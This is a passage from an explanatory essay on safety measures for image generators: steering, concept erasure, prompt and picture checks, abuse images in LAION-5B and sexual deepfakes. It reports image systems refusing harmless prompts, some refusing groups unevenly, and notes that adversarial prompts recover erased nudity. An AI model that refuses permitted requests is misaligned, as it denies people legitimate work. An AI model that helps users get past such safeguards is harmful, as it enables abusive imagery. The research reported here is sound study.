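*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known steering method, which extends the way image generators follow a prompt. Normally, the model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without any text. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which pushes the picture towards the prompt.

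Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, made with a written list of unwanted content such as violence, nudity and drug use. Let ε₀ be the prediction without text, ε_p the prediction with the prompt, ε_s the prediction with the list, and g the strength with which the model follows the prompt. The software then uses

guided prediction = ε₀ + g × [(ε_p − ε₀) − μ(ε_s − ε₀)].

μ gives each number in a prediction its own weight. The weight is zero wherever the prompt isn't pulling the picture towards the unwanted content, so harmless parts should change little. If the prompt pulls one number by 0.3 and the list pulls it by 0.4, a weight of 1 leaves a pull of −0.1, slightly away from the unwanted content.

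The method comes in four strengths. For prompts that would otherwise produce a nude image, the medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the stronger settings added more fabric until the bikini looked like a dress.

Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on 4,703 user-written Stable Diffusion prompts that were likely to produce inappropriate pictures. With the unfiltered version 1.4, 39% of the pictures were inappropriate. The method's strongest setting lowered this to 9%, and the team thinks most of the remainder were false alarms by its classifiers. Putting the same list in an ordinary negative prompt lowered the rate only to 18%.

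Steering also reduced a harmful stereotype. When the team asked for a "body" from each of 50 countries, more than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. With strong steering, the figures fell to 12% and 9%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, showed less of this bias than version 1.4 without steering, but more than version 1.4 with steering.

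The effect on quality is less clear. FID rose from 14.4 to 18.8 at the strongest setting, while the light data filter in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues changed it by at most 0.2. Human raters judged the steered picture at least as good as the original about 64% of the time, and the team concluded that people slightly preferred steering. But the 64% includes ties, so that conclusion doesn't follow. People preferred the original in the other 36% of cases, and the paper doesn't report how often they preferred the steered picture.

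The third prediction comes from the model itself, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all unwanted images from the training data. Brack and colleagues later developed this argument.

### Safer text encoders

SafeCLIP changes how the text encoder represents a prompt. Its developers fine-tuned CLIP so that the encoder would represent unsafe text much as it represents harmless text. Each training example had four items: a harmless caption and picture, and an unsafe counterpart of each. The image network can stay unchanged, but whoever trains the encoder needs a collection of unsafe examples.

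Friedrich and colleagues got their lowest unsafe output rate, 9.6%, by combining this encoder with filtered data. The edit can also damage harmless ideas that resemble the unwanted ones. In one example from *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024), the prompt involved a boy and the colour red, and the model drew a dog instead of the boy, presumably because red is close to blood. In another, the image of a chef slicing meat left out both the knife and the meat.

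To measure such damage, Vice and colleagues took ten harmless phrases close to each of seven unwanted categories and calculated how far the edit had moved them towards the encoder's output for an empty prompt. SafeCLIP moved the harmless phrases about as far as the unwanted concepts (17.5 and 16.6 on their scale). The test is hard because many of the phrases were figures of speech, such as "gut-wrenching laughter". Vice and colleagues were also promoting a rival method that leaves the encoder unchanged, and their combined score for safety and damage favours that method by design.

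### Erasing a concept from the model

Concept erasure trains the push away from unwanted content into the model itself, so that nobody has to apply it to each picture. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced a method called ESD that many later ones build on. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes the working model on a word such as "nudity". If ε₀ is the frozen copy's prediction without text, ε_c its prediction for the word, and η the strength of the edit, the working model learns to answer the word with

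ε₀ − η(ε_c − ε₀).

After training, the word moves a picture away from nudity instead of towards it. The developer doesn't need any nude pictures for this training, because the frozen copy has already learned what they look like.

Erasing a concept from a model usually affects other concepts too. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "red car" damaged pictures of red buses, while a model with "car" erased could still generate red cars. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also found that closely related concepts were lost or drawn with visual flaws.

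In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on seven kinds of NSFW content, and scored the unedited models on the same prompts. The table shows the share of pictures that still contained the unwanted content, converted from their erasure scores. The last column shows how much more closely pictures of "a person" resemble pictures of men than of women, with zero meaning no difference.

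| Model | Unwanted content when named | Unwanted content when described at length | Similar harmless concepts drawn | Lean towards men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (unfiltered) | 52.9% | 39.4% | 63.1% | 0.005 |
| with ESD | 19.5% | 29.3% | 48.0% | 0.007 |
| with MACE | 18.6% | 34.5% | 57.0% | 0.008 |
| with UCE | 37.6% | 33.3% | 61.9% | 0.006 |
| with CA | 40.5% | 34.0% | 58.6% | 0.011 |
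| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (filtered) | 33.8% | 43.9% | 73.2% | 0.009 |
| with FMN | 33.3% | 40.4% | 24.3% | −0.002 |

The best erasure methods blocked unwanted content better than filtering the training data did when a prompt named that content. They did much worse when a prompt described the content without naming it, which suggests that they partly cut the link between the word and the picture but left much of the model's ability to draw it. All five erasure methods made the model worse at drawing similar harmless things. The filtered model drew those things more reliably than unfiltered version 1.4 did, so filtering seems to do less of this damage than erasure, although the two versions also have different text encoders.

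Four of the five methods increased the lean towards men, but this is weak evidence because the changes are only a few thousandths and are reported without a margin of error. The filtered model also leaned towards men more than version 1.4 did. This could be because its filter removed more women than men, or because it has a new encoder.

Another reason erasing nudity affects women and men differently is that Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly draws women when given the prompt "nudity". In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), almost all of the 60 pictures it drew for that prompt showed female bodies. As a result, nearly every erasure method the paper tested removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. None of these measurements shows whether an edited model draws clothed women less well.

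Damage to pictures of people is a known risk, though. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), a study of video generators, describes nudity as "deeply entangled with human structure" and therefore hard to suppress without making people look worse. On one of the models it tested, two steering methods left nudity in about half of the videos, while the study's own erasure method left it in 11%. This resembles the anatomy argument against data filters, except that the model has already learned from nudes and the edit may damage what it learned.

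### Checks on prompts and pictures

Checks on prompts and finished pictures require nothing of the image model, but their classifiers have to learn from unsafe examples of their own.

A simple prompt check compares each prompt with a list of unwanted concepts and blocks those that are too similar. Offensive wording is a poor predictor of unsafe images. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that highly toxic prompts from the forum 4chan led to unsafe images 23% of the time, while much milder prompts from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images, did so 54% of the time. This may be because the Lexica prompts describe a scene in more detail.

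Image checks avoid this problem but miss some unsafe images. For *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues generated 36,000 NSFW images in varied settings. The classifiers they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual ones. The images were designed to expose failures, so miss rates on ordinary NSFW images are probably lower.

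Checks also block harmless requests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image systems on 1,800 harmless prompts that looked risky, such as a scene of crime in a video game, and a similar number of harmful ones. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or drew something harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts on sexual topics refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
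|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 36.5% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for software developers | 18.5% | 34.0% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a picture check | 2.0% | 7.5% | 19.5% |

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. Across categories and systems, safer behaviour went with more wrongful refusals. But the developer version of DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also handled more harmful ones safely. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its use of language models to check prompts.

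After refused prompts were reworded, Imagen 3 still refused half of the harmless ones on sexual topics, and only 66% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

Newer systems also differ a lot in how often they return a picture for an ordinary prompt. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IMPLICIT-Bench* with scenes such as a person sprinting on a track. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned a picture for 99.7% of the prompts. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21%, mostly when the scene touched on a stereotype about race, religion or profession.

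### Whose requests the checks refuse

Some systems refuse requests about certain groups more often than others. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested photo editing with models from OpenAI and Google. The models refused edits involving the word "gay" more often than edits involving "straight", and refused requests to make someone look Asian or Hispanic more often than requests involving Black or white people. The Google model refused much less often overall and answered repeated requests more consistently. If a system's answers to the same request vary, a single refusal is poor evidence of bias, so a tester has to send the request several times.

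Refusal rates can also vary with the country a prompt concerns. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL·E 3 rejected many prompts about politics, and rejected them more often when they concerned non-Western countries. The researchers counted a prompt as refused only after as many as 25 failed attempts. Imagen 3 produced images for every prompt. This kind of bias may come from a rule about political content, in which case a better nudity classifier wouldn't correct it.

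### Whether safety survives later changes

Developers often make a faster copy of a finished image model by distillation, which trains the copy to produce in about four steps what the original produces in 28 or 50. In the October 2026 study *Haste Makes Waste?*, Lior Ziv and Mahmood Sharif tested whether models stay safe after distillation. The table shows how often a nudity detector flagged pictures made from 1,000 explicit prompts.

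| Safeguard | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Its fast version | FLUX Dev | Its fast version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

The fast models generated more nudity than the originals, and erasure worked less well on them. EraseAnything, one of the newer methods, had almost no effect on the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Erasing the concept before distilling didn't solve the problem for FLUX, the only family on which Ziv and Sharif tried it. The most heavily compressed models were very sensitive to small changes in their parameters. Their direction representing "nudity" was also quite different from the one in full-length models, so standard erasure targeted the wrong direction.

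DICE, Ziv and Sharif's erasure method for fast models, lowered the share of pictures flagged by one detector to between 3% and 5%, with a small loss of quality. A second detector still flagged 27% to 43% of the same pictures. Some of those may be false alarms or merely suggestive, but a developer who relied on the first detector alone would think the problem was nearly solved.

Determined users can often recover erased concepts. Even with DICE, adversarial prompts produced nudity 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of prompt, and older methods usually did worse. Steering and picture checks are weaker still in an open-weight model, because they run as separate software that whoever runs the model can leave out. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica, which let the public generate pictures with Stable Diffusion, was apparently running it without the safety checker.

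Ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of the benefit of data filtering, so filtering isn't clearly more durable, but a user can't just switch it off.

### Changing who appears in the pictures

Developers can also try to correct how a model represents people after it has been trained. In 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique for DALL·E 2 that took effect when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI said only that it worked "at the system level". The simplest method is to add descriptive words to the prompt, as ChatGPT later did for DALL·E 3.

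In OpenAI's tests, users became 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The company didn't publish the starting figure, so the share could have risen from 5% to 60% or from 1% to 12%.

Fair Diffusion, a research method from 2023, steers the picture instead of adding words to the prompt. When a prompt names an occupation, the software picks a gender at random, using odds the developer or user has set, and steers the picture towards it. The odds could be even or match the actual share of women in the job. OpenAI's reweighting, by contrast, aimed only to restore the original balance.

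These corrections only work if the model follows the added instruction. Dai and colleagues tested this with Qwen-Image, an open-weight model, on scenes it tends to draw stereotypically. Where this tendency was strongest, the model followed 97% of requests that matched the stereotype but only 54% of requests that contradicted it. It drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation" and still drew a man when the prompt specified a woman. To correct a case like this, the developer would have to change the training.

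Software that rewrites prompts also needs to identify which stereotype a prompt may trigger. The best correction improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by 9.5 points when Dai and colleagues supplied the relevant stereotype, but no correction improved it by more than 2.9 points when the software had to find the stereotype.

Corrections can also introduce new unfairness. Cheng and colleagues cite reports from 2024 that Google's Gemini refused to draw white people while accepting similar prompts about other groups.

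### The same classifier before and after training

Output checks use the same kinds of classifier as data filters, and sometimes the same classifier. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, note that LAION labelled its datasets with two classifiers that are also used on generated pictures. They found that classifiers trained only on real photographs do worse on AI-generated images, which often have an artistic style or show several pictures in a grid. Auditing a classifier on photographs therefore gives only a rough idea of how it will treat a model's output.

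With that caution, the audited error rates can illustrate the effect of using a biased classifier on either generated pictures or training data. Suppose a service checks its generated pictures with the LAION classifier, which wrongly flagged 18.5% of harmless web photographs of women and 0.66% of harmless ones of men. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates on these pictures, and women are 20% of the chief executives the model draws, they will be about 17% of those users see. Filtering the training data with the same error rates would cause the same fall if the model faithfully reproduced the filtered data.

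If someone explicitly asks for a female chief executive, a model trained on the filtered data would probably still draw her well, but an output check would block nearly one in five finished pictures. Each mistake by an output check therefore affects the user more than a mistake in filtering the training data.

Mistakes made at this stage are also easier to discover and correct. A user who gets a refusal knows that something went wrong and can complain or try again, whereas people whose photographs a data filter discarded will probably never find out. The company can send matched requests for images of women and men, compare the refusal rates, and then change the threshold or replace the classifier without retraining the image model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that stricter rules are the main reason DALL·E 3 refused many more harmless prompts in ChatGPT than in the developer version.

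Some post-hoc measures, such as steering and erasure, lack this advantage because they alter a picture without telling the user. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose editing only the part of a picture that seems harmful and returning the rest, partly so that attackers can't use refusals to find the limits of the filter. If the software alters a harmless picture, the user gets no warning either. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses their method to state openly what it suppresses, which would at least tell users what to look for.

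### Combining early and late measures

Steering relies on what the model has learned about unwanted content, so it wouldn't work if a filter removed all of that content from the training data. Actual filters don't come close to doing so. Schramowski and colleagues found that steering worked even better on the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on version 1.4. The filter had evidently left enough unwanted content for the model to learn from, and Stability AI hadn't filtered the text encoder's training data in the same way.

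Vice and colleagues give figures for version 2.1 on the same collection of prompts.

| Later measure | Inappropriate pictures, version 1.4 (unfiltered) | Inappropriate pictures, version 2.1 (filtered) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 36.9% |
| SafeCLIP | 32.6% | 17.2% |
| Strong steering | 13.5% | 12.4% |

The filtered version did much better than the unfiltered one with SafeCLIP, but the difference almost disappeared with strong steering. Vice and colleagues took some of these figures from other papers, and the original test of steering measured a rate of 39% for unprotected version 1.4, so small differences mean little.

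If the pattern holds, the value of a data filter depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that steers every picture on its own servers gains little extra safety from filtering, though it may still want to avoid training on pictures of real abuse. Users of an open-weight model can turn the steering off, and any remaining protection then comes from the filter.

Later measures can help more with hate and self-harm, which filtering barely reduced, but output checks are weak at detecting them. Qu and colleagues scored classifiers on a scale that combines missed images and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual content but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Steering looks more promising, since it cut hateful pictures from 40% to 9% and self-harm pictures from 40% to 7% in the original test, although a classifier also judged those results.

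## Who pays when images are removed, and who pays when they are kept

Developers decide which images to filter out, but most of the harm falls on other people, and women are harmed heavily whether the images are removed or kept. Removing images hurts groups that the model then draws less often, and people who need pictures of the body for their work. Building the filters also harms the workers who label disturbing images to train them. Keeping the images hurts people whose abuse or private photographs are in the data, and it probably makes fake sexual images of real people easier to produce.

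### Groups that appear less often

If a model draws fewer female chief executives, millions of people may see the pictures, but no particular woman can show that it harmed her. People whose photographs a filter discards are also unlikely to find out. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work that describes data cleaning as a hard-to-detect form of erasure. The quality filter they audited was more likely to keep data related to Western countries than to other countries.

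Keeping every image doesn't depict these groups fairly either. Birhane and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions containing "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, and found 34,516. In 34% of them, the caption or web address also contained a word such as "porn" or "sex". For "Latina" the share was 28%. The word list included "hot" and "adult", so it probably caught some harmless pictures. Still, LAION's own tag marked only 164 of the 11,782 "Desi" images that matched the list as NSFW, and another 2,291 as "unsure".

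Such data includes many images of Latina and South Asian women, but the images are often pornographic. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, David Thiel, then a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes failed to generate clothed women even when prompted to. These women have more to gain from an accurate classifier, which would remove the pornography and keep the ordinary photographs, than from having no filter.

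### Artists and health educators

A filtered model can be less useful to artists who work with the nude, and the kinds of classifier used to filter training data can also hide their work on social media. Some of these artists may be glad if a filter keeps their pictures out of training data, since many artists don't want a model to imitate them.

Whether a classifier flags a work seems to depend a good deal on chance. Riccio and colleagues tested three classifiers on 143 censored works by almost 80 artists. All three passed 55 of the works and all three flagged 5, so the result for the other 83 depended on which classifier was used. The 5 works that all three flagged were no more explicit than the 55 they passed, but tended to place the body near the centre of the picture, with fewer objects around it.

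There is less evidence about how filtering affects health educators. A filter that treats a breast examination as explicit, as Microsoft's tool did, would remove pictures that help people learn to check for cancer. But nobody seems to have measured how well filtered models draw medical subjects, and educators can usually use real photographs or drawings instead.

### The workers who label harmful images

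People have to find and label the harmful images that classifiers learn from. In February 2022, OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with data workers in Kenya, to collect sexual and violent images for a pilot project. Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, TIME). According to a billing document, some belonged to "C4", OpenAI's internal category for child sexual abuse, and others showed rape or graphic deaths.

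OpenAI said that it had never wanted C4 images, that its training-data filters didn't need them, and that it hadn't opened the ones in question. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. Sama ended the pilot and cancelled its other work for OpenAI.

OpenAI didn't say which system the images were for. An account in the AI Incident Database gives DALL·E 2 as the presumed system. OpenAI released that model in April 2022, so images delivered in February may have come too late for its original filter.

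Perrigo's evidence about pay and distress comes from a larger project, in which Sama's workers labelled text for OpenAI. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama gave a higher range for wages, up to $3.74, and said its fee also covered other costs. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time.

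Former workers later petitioned Kenya's Parliament for stronger protections, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*. In *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, petitioners say the 51 moderators on the OpenAI account had to review some images as well as texts, many depicting murder, rape or child abuse. They say the moderators got too little warning and inadequate or no psychological support.

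Ending the work also hurt the labellers. Most of the roughly three dozen who labelled text moved to lower-paid projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70, and others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that they had objected because they relied on the job to provide for their families. Higher pay and real psychological support would probably have helped them more than cancellation.

These workers still have to label harmful material when a developer keeps harmful images in the training data, because the classifiers that check prompts and generated images also need labelled examples. OpenAI said that Sama's text labels contributed both to a detector built into ChatGPT and to OpenAI's efforts to clean training data.

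### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the LAION-5B dataset for images of child sexual abuse. He began with links that LAION's own classifier rated as very likely unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Thiel then looked for similar images elsewhere in the dataset and scanned those too. His team never viewed the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

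The search turned up 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, so he couldn't scan those pictures.

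LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. To clean the dataset, LAION compared it with about 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and with Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 matching links. It calls this number an upper bound and thinks more than half were already dead.

The bound, however, covers only abuse images that those organisations already knew about, and a link that is dead now may have worked when developers downloaded the pictures for training. LAION found nearly all the matches using fingerprints it had computed from the pictures themselves by early 2023, so it must have downloaded those pictures at some point.

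LAION removed about 65 million links, or 1.1% of the dataset, from the less strictly filtered of its two new versions. That is about 29,000 deletions for each matching link. Most of the deleted links had a punsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in their captions. Thiel had worried that a public correction would serve as a directory of abuse images, since anyone could compare the old dataset with the new one. The large number of deletions reduces that risk by making the 2,236 matching links hard to pick out.

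A permissive nudity filter can remove most known abuse images. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99, so even Stable Diffusion 2.1's threshold of 0.98 would have caught most of them. But Thiel's list included 92 images that scored below 0.95, so developers need to check fingerprints as well.

### Private photographs

LAION-5B also contained intimate pictures published without the subject's consent. Thiel didn't count these pictures, but he gave the example of nude mirror selfies, and thought most of the people in them had probably never wanted them distributed.

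Other photographs were innocent but private. Human Rights Watch (2024) found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset, some with information that made the children easy to trace. It had reviewed fewer than about 5,900 images, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. The total must be much larger, but nobody can estimate it from this sample unless the images were chosen at random. LAION found private information in only some of the 399 links Human Rights Watch reported, but removed every link that matched.

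Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, and estimated that thousands of them were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At the time, he knew of no platform that had removed any.

### Why these images are a separate case

Most of the debate over filtering weighs one group's losses against another's, but abuse images shouldn't be part of that comparison. Even if a developer could guarantee that a model would never produce a harmful picture, people whose abuse appears in the training data would still have a serious complaint, because the developer copied a record of a crime against them and used it to build a product.

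Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, says that abuse images in the data don't necessarily drastically change what a model can draw beyond what it could already produce by combining sexual content with children. They probably have some influence, and repeated copies may reinforce images of particular victims. Changing the model's output would, on its own, be a fairly weak reason to remove 1,008 images from 5.85 billion.

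It would be a poor excuse for a developer to say that nobody looks at the abuse images during training and that each has only a tiny effect, just as it would be for anyone else who kept a collection of them. The law is less clear than the morality. Thiel said the relevant laws usually target something more intentional than holding a thousand such images among billions, and that nobody was quite sure how they applied.

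A harder objection is that this reasoning would rule out nearly all photographs of people, since almost nobody on the web agreed to have their pictures used to train image models. But each new copy of an abuse image, or of a nude photograph shared without consent, repeats the original injury. People in ordinary holiday photographs have a milder complaint about privacy, which developers can reasonably weigh against the model's benefits. The children's photographs that Human Rights Watch found are somewhere in between.

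Removing known abuse images also does very little harm to other people, because each fingerprint identifies one particular picture, so the filter rarely removes a portrait or a painting by mistake. Intimate photographs are more difficult because a classifier can't detect whether someone agreed to their publication. A developer who wants to remove every non-consensual nude from web data therefore has to remove the consensual ones too.

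One solution is to include only nudes from sources that document consent, such as licensed photographs of life models, along with paintings and sculptures. This collection would be far smaller than what the web offers, but an image model could still learn from it how the parts of the body fit together.

### People targeted with sexual fakes

Fake sexual images harm people who may not appear in the training data. The user provides photographs of the target, and the model generates a nude body based on what it learned from pictures of other people.

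Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, nearly all made to draw a particular real person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer with a powerful graphics card. Of about 2,000 such models that the team examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Not all the targets were celebrities in the usual sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

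These are counts of models, and many of the models may have harmless uses, though each can produce any number of fakes. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures and relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", while well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so creators had a reason to hide what a model was for.

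*Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), an audit of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union, linked one in 14 of the women to deepfake pornography, compared with one in 500 of the men. A second audit, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), linked 50 of the 720 members of the European Parliament to deepfake pornography, and 46 of the 50 were women.

"Linked" covers finished fakes, but also old search results and pages that may never have held any. When the team checked, manipulated sexual images of eight members of the European Parliament, all women, were online. For 22 members, the team found pages that showed the politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an app for making nude fakes.

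Children are targets too. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Where the foundation recorded age and gender, 98% of the images showed girls. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but hundreds of British under-18s have reported nude or sexual images of themselves that they say are fake or manipulated (Internet Watch Foundation, *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*).

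It is hard to know how many of these fakes a training-data filter would have prevented. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) blame the fakes mainly on a few open-weight models whose developers trained them on web data containing pornography and released them with weak safeguards. They contrast the first Stable Diffusion models with DALL·E 2, and know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 to make sexual fakes of individuals on a large scale. But besides filtering the training data, OpenAI checked prompts and pictures and kept the model's parameters private, so the contrast doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

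Their figures for video generators, which compare ten families of open-weight models, are a little more informative. Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the search hits in sexual Reddit communities and 16% in ordinary ones, while Mochi 1 accounted for 0.2% and 4.4%. Both are open, so openness can't explain the difference, but their training data or their quality could. On Civitai, Wan 2.x was popular for both kinds of video, making up 94% of the sexual ones and 91% of the others.

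A nudity filter should at least make more work for someone creating fakes, who then has to train the model on bodies as well as a face. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles reduce harm even when they don't prevent it. But one person can do the extra training and share the result with everyone else. Sharing is fairly concentrated, though. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, and one of them had uploaded 975. A platform that banned its most active uploaders could remove many of these models without anyone changing the training data.

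### Who sets the threshold

Developers suffer some of the harm from a bad filter, such as lost users and bad publicity, but this puts more pressure on them to satisfy users than to protect anyone else. When users complained about Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI relaxed the filter within weeks. By contrast, LAION-5B stayed online for more than a year, although LAION's leaders had discussed the risk of abuse images as early as 2021, according to 404 Media. Thiel began his search after someone else suspected the dataset contained such images but could not get anyone to act.

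Users of open-weight models can also work around the developer's filtering. Someone who wants to generate nudity can download a model that another user has already altered. Creţu and colleagues needed only 1,000 pictures of children to undo most of the effect of filtering children out.

People whom the model rarely draws can't do the same. A woman who thinks a model draws too few women can fine-tune her own copy, but that doesn't change the pictures everyone else makes with the original. People who object to filtering out nudity can therefore reverse it more easily than people who object to filtering out ordinary pictures of women.

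Targets of sexual fakes have even less control. Shultz and colleagues criticise European Union rules for applying only after the harm and for relying on victims to find and report the fakes. American and British rules now require removal within 48 hours. But reporting doesn't always work. In Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026), the British broadcaster Narinder Kaur says that more than 20 pornographic fakes of her have circulated on X despite her repeated reports to the police. Search results can also outlast the fakes. More than a month after one website was seized, Shultz found 47 records from it on Google.

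Outsiders can hold a developer to account only if they can see the data. Thiel and Human Rights Watch could examine LAION-5B because it was public, while companies' private datasets mostly go unexamined. This openness exposed LAION to criticism that a more secretive organisation might have avoided. Thiel asked for more transparency about training data and did not want to end open models. Companies could also let independent auditors check private datasets for known abuse images and measure the filters' error rates for different groups, without publishing the data.

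### Which costs a better classifier would remove

Imagine a classifier that applies its written definition without any mistakes. Some of the costs would disappear, but others don't come from mistakes.

| Cost | With a perfect classifier | What else could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter removes harmless pictures of women | Disappears | Reweighting |
| The filter removes more women because the web sexualises them | Remains | Adding ordinary pictures of women |
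| The model sees little nude art or medical imagery | Remains if the definition covers them | A narrower definition |
| A filter for children also removes playgrounds and young mothers | Remains | Removing sexual images instead |
| Intimate photographs stay in the data without consent | Remains if the definition allows nudity | Using sources that document consent |
| Labellers have to view disturbing images | Remains | Fewer viewings, better pay and support |

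Much of the loss is probably avoidable. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the images it removed for DALL·E 2 broke none of its rules, and classifiers differ so much in their errors on images of women that choosing another one could help. Nobody has published the human-checked samples needed to measure how much is avoidable.

Better engineering can't settle what counts as pornography. Riccio and colleagues describe a long dispute among scholars over whether a picture can be both art and pornography, and some artists blur the line on purpose. Developers have to draw the line somewhere, and they could at least publish where they draw it.

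Improving a classifier also takes more labelled examples, but the burden on labellers depends on which mistakes the developer wants to fix. Teaching a classifier to catch more violence or abuse requires people to look at such images, while teaching it not to flag ordinary portraits of women mostly requires them to label ordinary portraits, which does them no harm. The errors that remove women from the data are therefore among the least harmful for labellers to correct.
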